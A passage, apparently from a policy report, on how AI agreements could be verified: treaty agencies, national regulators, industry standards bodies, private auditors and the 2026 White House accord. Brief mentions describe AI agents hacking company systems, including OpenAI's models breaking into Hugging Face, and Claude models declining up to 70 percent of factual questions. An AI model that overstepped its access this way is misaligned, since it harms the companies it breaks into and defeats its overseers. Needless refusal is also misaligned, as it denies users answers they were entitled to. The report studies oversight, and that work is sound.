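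All members may monitor each other with satellites and other intelligence, and they promise not to interfere with this monitoring. The United States and China also each run a full verification effort, and the technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces. For these two, the agency works much like the test ban network, since it supplies evidence that they can judge for themselves. The other members have no such right, and they answer to a Council on which they have no seat.

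A member that suspects another would proceed like this:

1. It notifies the suspected country, the Director-General and the Council. The suspected country must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site.
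3. If the Council agrees, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Both the accuser and the host have to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.
4. The Council decides whether there was a violation. It can then demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

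The consensus rule matters most for challenge inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model here, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The test ban treaty would require 30 of 51 council members to vote in favor. Under the MIRI draft, China could block the inspection of a suspected secret site on its territory, and the United States could do the same. Either country could also block a Council finding that it was in violation.

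Scher and colleagues concentrate power this way because they think that no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers and that a small Council can change the rules quickly. They also expect both countries to insist on reaching their own conclusions, whatever an agency tells them. But if the Council is deadlocked, the remaining check on a great power is the threat of protective action, which a member may take as a last resort without the Council's prior approval and which the Council reviews afterwards. The agency might therefore fail to make disputes involving its two most important members less likely to end in force, which is part of its purpose.

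The authors acknowledge that governments do not currently want such a treaty. They sketch a gradual route to it, starting with US-Chinese declarations and information exchanges.

### Other designs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. An oversight body modeled on the IAEA or the chemical weapons inspectorate would collect declarations, keep a register of chips and equipment, and coordinate inspections. It could go further than either of those bodies if it also issued licenses that chips need to keep working, because it could then enforce a decision without waiting for the Security Council.

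Their plan is much less definite about who would control this power. The body could be a treaty organization or an arrangement among the main chip-producing countries. Either this body or national regulators could appoint the inspectors, and export rules might come from a separate council under the G7, the OECD or the UN. These choices matter because a club of chip producers could deny chips to countries that had no say in its decisions.

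*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop in phases from the AI summits and the network of national AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. It would develop safety standards, help share the benefits of AI, and only later try out inspections of data centers. This order gives countries a reason to join before they have to admit inspectors, but it delays the inspections.

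The UN's existing AI bodies do not carry out inspections. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue in 2025 to assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. Germany and Canada signed the request, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). An agency with only the signatories as members could not inspect the countries where companies train most of the leading models.

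The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Security Council meeting that states should have evaluation and verification systems for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in November for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year. Neither report specifies who would appoint the overseers or vote on their findings.

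China's own project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). When China proposed it in 2025, China emphasized sharing the technology and coordinating rules, not inspections.

### Secrets, speed and powerful members

An agency that collects secrets from many countries is an obvious target for spies, some of whom may already be on its staff. In the 1990s, governments lent inspectors to the UN mission disarming Iraq. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The UN responded by employing the successor mission's inspectors directly, which reduces the risk of divided loyalties but cannot eliminate it.

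Secrets are safer if inspectors never take them away. In the MIRI draft, inspectors examine code and data under supervision, the site logs their access, and no storage device leaves the building. Members also do not get models that others trained. These protections are hard to reconcile with the agency's duty to pass everything on to the United States and China. A French AI company, for example, would open its training code to an agency that reports to the home governments of its strongest competitors. An agency could avoid this by sending the same limited results to all members, but the United States and China would then have to trust it more than Scher and colleagues expect.

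The IAEA's record on speed is poor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the agency had existed for about thirteen years before its members agreed on the model for its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations. Even the deadlines in the MIRI draft could be too long for a hidden site. If an accuser waited five days for an explanation and another day for access, a site like the example could perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit, in those six days.

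Still, much of the delay in these cases came from governments, and an agency's technical work can be faster. Inspectors who already live at a declared site can refuse a run before it starts. In urgent cases, the MIRI draft also allows the Director-General to tighten a threshold immediately, for thirty days, before the Council has to approve the change. The test ban network shows that monitoring can begin before a treaty enters into force. Governments could start counting chips through a preparatory body while they negotiate inspections.

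The most serious objection is that the agency would depend on powerful members, because the IAEA offers little reassurance on this point. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. The IAEA has therefore spent its history checking mostly weaker states, whereas an AI agency's main task would be to check the two strongest. If either stopped paying or withdrew its inspectors, the agency in the MIRI design would lose much of its funding and the approvals its training rules depend on.

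An agency that left out the great powers would be useless, so they need a large say, though not complete control. For example, a council could require American and Chinese consent to change the training limits, while a majority that included elected members decided on inspections. Small states would then have a real part in the judging. But the United States and China would have to accept that they could lose a vote about their own sites, and neither has an obvious reason to do so.

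Some researchers doubt that governments will create one central agency and expect several overlapping institutions instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports their arguments that private companies play a much larger role in AI than in nuclear technology, and that countries do not share a view of AI's dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an agency is needed, and their technical design doesn't depend on the answer. The party making a claim would keep control of its own hardware and data, and several neutral facilities in different countries could check it. The same equipment could serve a global treaty, an agreement among a few countries, or domestic law.

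## National regulators whose work is checked from above

A national regulator has powers that foreign inspectors rarely get. It can enter a data center unannounced, demand documents, and fine or prosecute a company that lies to it. In a federated arrangement, each state uses these powers to inspect its own companies. Outsiders then verify compliance indirectly, by reviewing the regulator's legal powers, staff and methods, and a sample of its case files.

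This arrangement appeals to companies and their governments because everyone who sees the code answers to the home state. Outsiders also have less to check, since a country may have hundreds of data centers but needs only one AI regulator. A regulator that suspects a forbidden run can stop it the same day, without waiting for a foreign council to vote. Governments that would refuse a rival's inspectors might accept a review of their laws and agencies, because almost all of them already accept such reviews of their airline and banking regulators.

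### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call their version of this idea jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. It would work like this:

1. The organization writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
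2. Each state puts the standards into domestic law. In the version that the paper sketches, states would license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of compute, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would describe their data, training procedure and hardware to the regulator before they started.
3. The organization examines whether the state has adopted the rules and can enforce them, then grants or refuses certification.
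4. Participating states ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them. They can also refuse to sell chips to that country.

The example data center would need its own license, and its owner could not rent chips to an unlicensed AI company. Any training run longer than about three days would also need a license.

Sanctions often fail because each government would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest an optional fifth step, in which a state must write the trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Governments would then have to act to avoid enforcing the agreement. But fewer states might sign such an agreement, and it could start to collapse if one large market left.

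Small states could ask the organization to monitor their companies, while keeping the power to punish violations. Otherwise a country with no AI specialists might lose access to foreign markets because it could not staff a regulator.

The standards could still reveal some secrets. A sensible compute limit depends on how efficient the best algorithms are, which leading companies try to hide. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a limit without explaining it, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. They concede that an unexplained recommendation may persuade fewer people. Their scheme also covers only civilian AI, not military training runs.

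### What reviews of aviation and banking catch

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors examine a country's laws, its licensing of pilots and airlines, its inspectors and its accident investigations, and ICAO publishes how fully the country follows the international standards. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so it relies on other regulators for enforcement, as when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bars the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short.

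This process worked in Thailand. In January 2015, ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses in the way Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, ICAO published a warning in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand created a new regulator, which rechecked the airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. The FAA, which makes its own assessments, did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

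The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering, uses peer review. Officials from other countries spend about two weeks in the country under review, where they interview regulators, police and banks. They grade its laws against 40 recommendations and separately grade how well its system achieves 11 outcomes. The member governments debate the report and adopt it by consensus, with the reviewed country taking part.

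By 2022, 76 percent of the countries reviewed had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent ten years earlier. But while 52 percent had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, only 9 percent were getting effective results. Without the second set of grades, reviewers would have passed many regulators that did little. An AI certifier would also need to grade laws and results separately, because a country can pass a licensing law much faster than it can hire people able to audit a training run.

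The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts countries with serious failings in their controls on money laundering on a public "grey list". IMF economists estimated in 2021 that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. FATF has applied this penalty less reliably to powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible grades for both its rules on company ownership and their results, but FATF never put it on the list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

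So peer review can identify a weak regulator, even in a powerful country. The number of weak regulators it misses is harder to estimate, because one that fooled the reviewers would appear in the statistics as a good one.

### Two inspectorates in the same plants

Inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, have checked civil nuclear plants in its member states since 1960. When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty later that decade, the Soviet Union objected that Western Europe would be inspecting itself. The Europeans did not want a second set of inspectors doing the same work. Under an agreement signed in 1973, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA checked their findings. IAEA inspectors could do much of this by watching Euratom's inspections, but could also take their own measurements.

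The two bodies still duplicated a lot of work, so in 1992 they agreed to share more of it. They plan inspections together and send one inspector where one can do the job. They also use common cameras, seals and measuring instruments. As with ABACC in South America, the IAEA must reach its own conclusions, so it has to confirm that a shared instrument works and that nobody has altered the data. The new arrangement let the IAEA spend far fewer inspector days in Europe.

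A national AI regulator and an outside body could share a power meter at the example data center on the same terms, provided each could test it. Euratom is a favorable case, however, because its inspectors come from many countries and work for the European Commission, so German officials are not the only ones judging German plants. An outside body would have less reason to trust a purely national regulator, so it would want to take more of the measurements itself.

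### What the national AI institutes do together

No international body certifies AI regulators yet. The nearest thing is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

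The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran their first joint testing exercise in late 2024, on Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 405B. All three gave it the same set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, while the UK got 94.8 and the US 96.4. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that when the teams shared their code and logs, they found differences in their limits on answer length and in how they extracted the final answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. On a reading test, where the teams deliberately wrote their own prompts, the scores ranged from 73.3 percent for the UK to 82.7 for the US, which had spent more time improving its prompts.

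*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which nine institutes tested whether two open models' safeguards held up in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to trick the model. Singapore ran the tests, and each institute had people grade the answers in languages it knew. The safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model.

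The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for fraud, and others were innocent jobs with a hidden trap. One model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 percent. Two other models graded the results and disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 percent of cases, usually because they were more lenient. For example, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

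A second part of this exercise tested the hacking skills of two AI models. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia changed the prompts, the tools and the computing allowance, and found that most of these changes made little difference. The choice of test mattered most, because both models did far worse on one set of hacking problems than on the other.

The United States does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises, though the hacking tests used software from its institute, CAISI. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Two members, Singapore and South Korea, have since run their own exercise. They agreed on scenarios in which an agent might leak data, then tested agents with separate methods. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports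 that in Singapore's runs of one scenario, two models completed every task correctly but never handled the data entirely safely.

The institutes met again in Seoul in July 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced their first common guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contains that guidance, and advises testers to define exactly what they are measuring, score all models by the same criteria, and record every change to a prompt. It does not cover tests of agents or how to interpret results. It also does not commit any government to accept another's findings, and the institutes have not announced a scheme of mutual recognition. They are learning to measure the same things in the same way, which a federated system would need, but they do not yet check one another's work as regulators.

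### Testing before release in 2026

In the United States and Britain, governments test unreleased models with the developer's consent. The two countries' AI safety institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They ran "separate but complementary tests" (MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results*, 2024) and then shared their results. British testing still depends on developers' cooperation.

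In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Participation is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The following month, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of current testing and of how the United States governs new risks.

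The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it and reduce the dangers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models itself and imposing fines, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. China requires companies to file security assessments before they offer generative AI to the public, but those assessments are mostly about content.

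Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would soon license developers. The United States still has no federal licensing system for AI models, so an outside body would have no American licensing decisions to review. Certification could start with the EU's system, but most of the companies that certification is meant to cover are outside the EU.

### Regulators that favor their own companies

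A government that wants its companies to lead in AI has a reason to inspect them gently. In a similar case in aviation, the FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and a faulty flight-control system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The United States had scored far above the world average in ICAO's audits, but ICAO's auditors check whether an authority has suitable laws, staff and procedures and do not recheck the aircraft it has certified. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash and the EU followed a day later, both before the FAA acted. European and Chinese regulators made their own assessments before they let it fly again.

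An AI regulator could protect a company without falsifying any results. The joint exercises show how much freedom a tester has. A model looks less capable, and therefore less dangerous, if the tester writes careless prompts or picks a very difficult set of hacking problems. A lenient AI grader would also miss some of the harmful behavior.

Shared test methods would remove most of these choices. If the home regulator and a foreign institute used the same questions, prompts and grading rules, a large difference between their scores would need an explanation. The two bodies would have to compare their code first, since the gap of more than six points in the mathematics test had an innocent cause. They would also have to keep some questions secret from developers.

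If a regulator does not report violations it knows about, shared methods do not help, but spot checks by outsiders might. Suppose a regulator declares that all 60 of its large data centers follow the rules but is covering up violations at three. Outsiders who recheck ten sites at random have a 43 percent chance of choosing at least one of the three. Repeating the random draw each year raises the chance to 81 percent over three years. If the regulator is covering up violations at only one site, the chance is 17 percent a year. Outsiders would do better to recheck the most important companies every time, since a government is most likely to protect those. These checks work only if a recheck would uncover the violation and the state lets the outsiders in. Letting them in gives up some of the secrecy that made the federated arrangement attractive.

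Observers need less access. Specialists from another country's institute or a private auditor could watch the home regulator run its tests and see the scores without handling the model. This is close to what the IAEA did with Euratom. An observer can notice a careless test or a question the regulator chose not to ask, but will learn nothing about a data center the regulator never visits.

A powerful country that fails its review would be hard to penalize. If the United States lost its certification, other countries would have to ban goods that American AI had helped to produce, which could include a large share of the world's software. FATF's reluctance to list the United States suggests that they would try to avoid doing so. A threat to ban one model is more believable, just as regulators could ground one type of aircraft without closing their airports to all American planes. The EU can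 already restrict a model on its own market, wherever the developer is based. A country that buys AI from abroad also has less reason than the home government to excuse the company that made it. But control over its own market gives it little influence over a model that the developer uses only internally.

### Services that cross borders

A company might train a model in one country and run it on servers in a second, while a firm in a third builds it into a product for customers in a fourth. Each national regulator would see only part of this. *Beyond Training* argues that the stages after training increasingly matter, because longer reasoning and the software tools around a model can give it new abilities. It also notes that states can agree to set up shared certification authorities and recognize each other's certificates. Both measures would be useful for a service that spans several countries.

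In this example, the server operator might produce a signed record of which model and safety software it ran. A shared authority would certify the equipment that produces the record, and regulators in all four countries would accept the record. Without such an authority, the operator might need four separate approvals, or three of the regulators would have to rely on the fourth's approval.

Trager and colleagues point out that the international certification system for electrical goods forbids countries from repeating each other's tests, so that no country can use retesting to obstruct foreign products. If mutual recognition of AI certificates followed the same rule, importing countries could no longer run their own tests, which are one of the better protections against a regulator that favors its own country's companies. States could compromise by accepting certificates routinely while keeping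 the right to retest a model when they have specific grounds for suspicion.

Certificates of this kind are also better suited to companies than to governments. *Beyond Training* examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI in use and found that fifteen rely on technology that is already used commercially. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the AI itself.

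## Industry bodies and private auditors

AI companies could also organize verification themselves, through a joint body or by hiring auditors. Most of the people who can judge a training run work for companies that do such runs, and those companies already hold the code, the logs and the chips. At the example data center, an auditor under contract could read the job records, interview the engineers and compare their answers with the electricity bills, without a treaty or a search warrant. The company might also show a contractor things it would not show a rival government's inspector, because it can sue a contractor who leaks them.

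Private arrangements can start quickly too. The European Commission waited more than five years between proposing the AI Act and gaining the power to enforce the Act's duties for the largest models. Six American companies promised in September 2026 to bring in outside auditors, and have since agreed to do so by December 31. A company can also act on a bad test result without waiting for anyone. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the six companies signed.

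Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, cite an encouraging precedent in the American railroads, which agreed among themselves on standard time zones in 1883. Congress didn't write the zones into law until 1918. But nobody had to police the agreement, because a railroad that kept its own time would mainly have confused its own passengers. An AI company that skips a safety test may get its model to market first. An industry scheme for AI therefore needs someone who can catch and punish members that break the rules, and the plans of 2026 differ mostly on who that should be.

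### Three chief executives' plans

Over five weeks in June and July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three want independent outsiders to test these models before release. They also want a single US-led body to set standards, certify the companies that meet them, and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous.

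Amodei and Hassabis disagree about how much power the US government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency for AI that could block a release, as the FAA can ground an aircraft. Hassabis proposes a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. He expects industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need top technical staff and a lot of compute, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

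Altman's company, OpenAI, has since supported both private and public measures. It has worked with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, and it also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the act would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Amodei has asked for something similar, with "employee-like access" for teams that check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Evaluators who work on site can notice a training run that is missing from the records, which they could not do if they only received the finished model.

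The act's prospects are poor. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

### How American brokers police themselves

FINRA is a self-regulatory body, an organization of companies that sets and enforces rules for its members. It took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis is a law of 1938, and it works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The system works like this:

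1. FINRA drafts a rule. The SEC publishes it for comment and, in most cases, must approve it before it takes effect.
2. FINRA's own employees examine the firms. The firms' fees pay for these examiners, but no firm can choose who examines it.
3. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.
4. The SEC inspects FINRA itself. It can change FINRA's rules, remove its officers or revoke its registration.

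A scandal on the Nasdaq stock market showed why the fourth step is needed. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was supposed to police the dealers, but they had a lot of influence over it. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to do so, and the association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

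Without the SEC, the association could have ignored the economists. They could find the pattern only because share prices are public. Outsiders would find it harder to notice that an AI industry body had become lax in enforcing its rules, because most AI test results aren't public.

The SEC also protects firms from FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Courts have shielded much of the brokers' self-regulation from antitrust suits because a public agency supervises it. An unsupervised body of AI companies would have a weaker legal position if it tried to keep a competitor's model off the market.

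### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI safety standards body. They were already discussing it before Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. At first they wanted federal oversight, but Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies decided to go ahead anyway and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

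The authority, whose name is still tentative, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors. This work is useful even without the power to punish anyone. Common tests would make results from different companies comparable, and an auditor that approved everything could lose its certificate. Companies might also tell each other about incidents they would hesitate to announce publicly.

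Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers are still undefined. The reported outline also leaves open who would choose among the certified auditors and who would read their reports. FINRA can threaten a broker with expulsion because the law makes membership a condition of doing business. An AI company that left the authority could keep selling its models, unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership.

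Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has the opposite worry. He accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. The founders of an unsupervised authority could write tests that they pass easily and that smaller firms cannot afford to run. The SEC's power to review rules and hear appeals is a check on both problems.

### The White House accord

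Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement on September 29, 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Microsoft did not sign. Each company promises to do the following:

1. Maintain "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats.
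2. Give internal teams enough authority to ensure that its models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
3. Bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work.
4. Set up an independent committee of its board to review the internal and external reports.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors will therefore start up to a month before they have minimum standards to check against, and they have no deadline for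 finishing.

Under these terms the company writes the standard, picks the auditor, and receives the report through its own directors. It does not have to publish the results or give them to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it provides no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can charge a company that breaks a public promise with deceiving consumers, but Duball points out that Trump left the commission out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

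Even the word "independent" is undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that helped design the controls it later judges, or that accepts a scope leaving out the main risks. She would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, and outside review of the auditors' work. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she would profit from strict standards, but her objection is sound. American law already addresses the same problem in financial auditing. It requires a committee of independent directors to hire a listed company's auditor, bars the auditor from selling the client many other services, and subjects audit firms to public inspection. Of these safeguards, the accord has adopted only the committee of directors.

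Outside auditors could still help, because internal controls have already failed at least once. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, according to a New York Times report that Duball summarizes. An auditor who had read those warnings could have taken them to the board, though the directors would still have had to act on them.

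### Private verifiers with a public license

Governments could leave the testing to private firms but decide which firms may do it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed this in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". Their starting point was that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies lack the legitimacy to decide what risks the public should bear. The proposal works in five steps:

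1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and leaves the methods open.
2. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods can achieve these outcomes.
3. The law requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice.
4. The regulators compete for this business, so they have a reason to find better and cheaper methods.
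5. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the license of any that fall short.

Fathom, an organization that Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs, promotes a version in which "independent verification organizations" design and run the tests, and several of them compete to verify each kind of claim. The government can revoke the license of a verifier that has misled it, lost its independence or fallen behind the technology.

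Verification can be voluntary if developers benefit from it. Hadfield and Freedman describe a bill, introduced by legislators in Ohio, that would give a developer that submits to a licensed verifier a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care. Anyone suing the developer would then have to prove that it was careless despite the verification. In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a related bill, SB 813, in 2025. Insurers could also charge verified companies less, and government agencies could buy only from them.

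The presumption would make a lenient verifier more harmful, because an injured person would have a harder case to prove after the developer had passed an easy test. The developer also chooses its verifier, so verifiers might compete by being easy to satisfy. The government could guard against this by revoking licenses, but officials who cannot test a model themselves may struggle to tell a good verifier from a bad one. Still, checking verifiers is easier than testing every model. Officials could, for example, give several verifiers the same model with a hidden flaw and see which ones find it.

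In Europe, governments authorize private firms, known as notified bodies, to verify medical devices, and manufacturers choose and pay them. One of these firms, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality controls of PIP, a French manufacturer that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after PIP had sold implants for hundreds of thousands of women. The EU has since tightened its supervision of notified bodies and required them to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. Ohio or any other state that licenses AI verifiers could adopt both reforms from the start.

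### How much the auditor gets to see

Readers can learn little from a clean audit report unless they know how thorough the audit was. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, proposes that auditors state this on a common scale of four "AI Assurance Levels".

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular AI system by auditors with restricted access, roughly what leading companies already buy from outside evaluators. At Level 2, the auditors examine the whole company, see more confidential information and rely less on what its managers tell them. AVERI considers Level 2 a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 3 requires even deeper access. Level 4 is continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors, and AVERI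 thinks governments could base a treaty on it.

In the data center example, a Level 1 auditor could test the model that the company declared and never learn that the same chips had trained another one. A Level 2 auditor might find the second run in the job records, but only if the company had recorded it honestly. Only Level 4 is meant for a company that falsifies its records, and nobody can yet provide it. The accord does not specify a level of access, so two companies could both keep their promise to hire an auditor while one buys a far shallower audit than the other.

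The accounting profession is also moving toward auditing AI. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. She argues that AI audits need both accountants, who know how to check controls and evidence, and technical evaluators, who understand how models behave.

### Companies testing each other

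A competitor has the skills to audit an AI company and doesn't need the client's fee. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that these would not interfere with the tests, and both published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks or making drugs, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant than o3 to some attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions,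 while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

The companies thus published unflattering facts about each other's products, and sometimes about their own. But the models were already on sale, so neither company was deciding whether the other could release one. Each company had also developed its tests on its own models, which made direct comparisons unreliable. And the exercise covered only how models answered, so it could not have shown how much compute a company used or what it was training in secret.

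Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue. A company that opens its model to a rival runs the risk that the rival will use the answers to train its own models.

In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" let rivals test their models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. None of the other industry plans includes Chinese companies in the checking. After signing the White House accord, Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", AFP reported. Two companies that test each other can easily trade favors. This would be harder in a larger group where no company tests the one that tests it, though all of them would still share an interest in keeping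 regulators away.

### Who controls the examiner

Companies that pay for their own examination can influence it without bribing anyone. They can choose the examiner, narrow the scope, limit the access or keep the report private. Evidence on paid auditors in other industries, and on the Boeing employees who helped certify the 737 MAX, gives reason to take this seriously. The arrangements leave the companies with very different amounts of control:

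| Arrangement | Sets the standard | Picks the examiner | Sees the results | Can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July plans | One US-led body | Not settled, but all want outsiders | The body | The body, by restricting access; for Amodei, a federal agency that can block release |
| Standards Authority | The authority | Not settled; the authority certifies auditors | Not settled | Not settled |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | The company's board committee | Nobody under the accord |
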